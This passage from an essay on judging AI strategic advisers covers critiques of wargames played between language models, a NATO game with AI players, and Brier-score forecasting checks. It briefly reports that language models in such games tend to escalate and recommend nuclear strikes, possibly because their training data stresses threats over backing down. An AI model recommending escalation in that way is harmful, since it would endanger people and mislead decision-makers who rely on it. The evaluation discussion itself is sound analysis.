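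Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games without people as wargames. Wargames exist to study human judgement, and games between language models provide data only about language models. They suspect that models escalate partly because published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public to deter others, and discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the models' training data.

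Their argument is convincing if the aim is to predict what human leaders would do, but weaker if the aim is to evaluate the AI itself. Somebody who plans to use a model as an adviser should want to know that it tends to recommend nuclear strikes, and Panda and Reddie accept that we can learn about a model's own behaviour from such games. But one model's win over another is doubtful evidence that its advice would help us against a human enemy. As with simulated pupils, we can trust the ranking of two advisers only if the simulated enemy's mistakes favour neither of them, and an enemy built from a similar model may well overlook the same things as the adviser.

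NATO's Joint Warfare Centre tried a game called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* in November 2025, first with AI playing every part. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the story was coherent but that the AI made critical procedural failures. A coherent story can hide broken rules, so a model might appear to win a battle with ships it had already lost. Performance improved considerably when people took part and the designers gave the AI its rules in a more structured form. Panda and Reddie likewise think language models are best used to write scenarios, help umpires and analyse notes, which could make games with human players cheap enough to repeat more often.

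Every game is built on the assumptions of the people who write its rules. If the rules say that bombing a village removes insurgents, an adviser that recommends bombing will win. A designer in 1965 could easily have written that rule into a game about Vietnam, because many American leaders believed it.

### Checking forecasts along the way

Every plan depends on predictions, and some of them come due within weeks. An evaluator can ask the strategist for the probability that insurers will cover ships in the strait by the end of the month, or that the enemy will lay more mines after the first convoy. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one forecast is:

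(p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Over many forecasts, a strategist can expect its best average score by stating its real beliefs, since exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. Tetlock later helped run large political forecasting tournaments in which some people were consistently more accurate than others, so the method can reveal differences in skill.

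Judging strategic advice by forecasts takes more of them than one might think. Suppose a strategist gives 70 per cent to events that do happen 70 per cent of the time. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50 per cent. Detecting this difference reliably takes about 165 independent forecasts, and forecasts within one campaign aren't independent, because a single surprise can make a dozen of them wrong. Even so, a staff could collect 165 forecasts in a few months, but it could never observe 80 campaigns. The forecasts can stay secret as long as someone outside the planning team records them before the events.

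Good forecasts don't guarantee good advice. Suppose the strategist estimates that escorting convoys has a 70 per cent chance of reopening the strait and that negotiating has a 40 per cent chance. The true chances are 70 and 90 per cent. The commander follows the advice and escorts the convoys, so only the first forecast can be scored, and it is accurate. The strategist could keep an excellent forecasting record while recommending the worse option every time.

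For small, repeated choices, a staff can reduce this problem by sometimes choosing at random between options it considers equally good, such as two departure times for a convoy. This tests the forecasts for both options and creates a fair comparison, as rounding did in Vietnam. No government will choose between escorts and negotiations at random, so the strategist's forecasts about the option it rejected will have to rest on games, history and argument.
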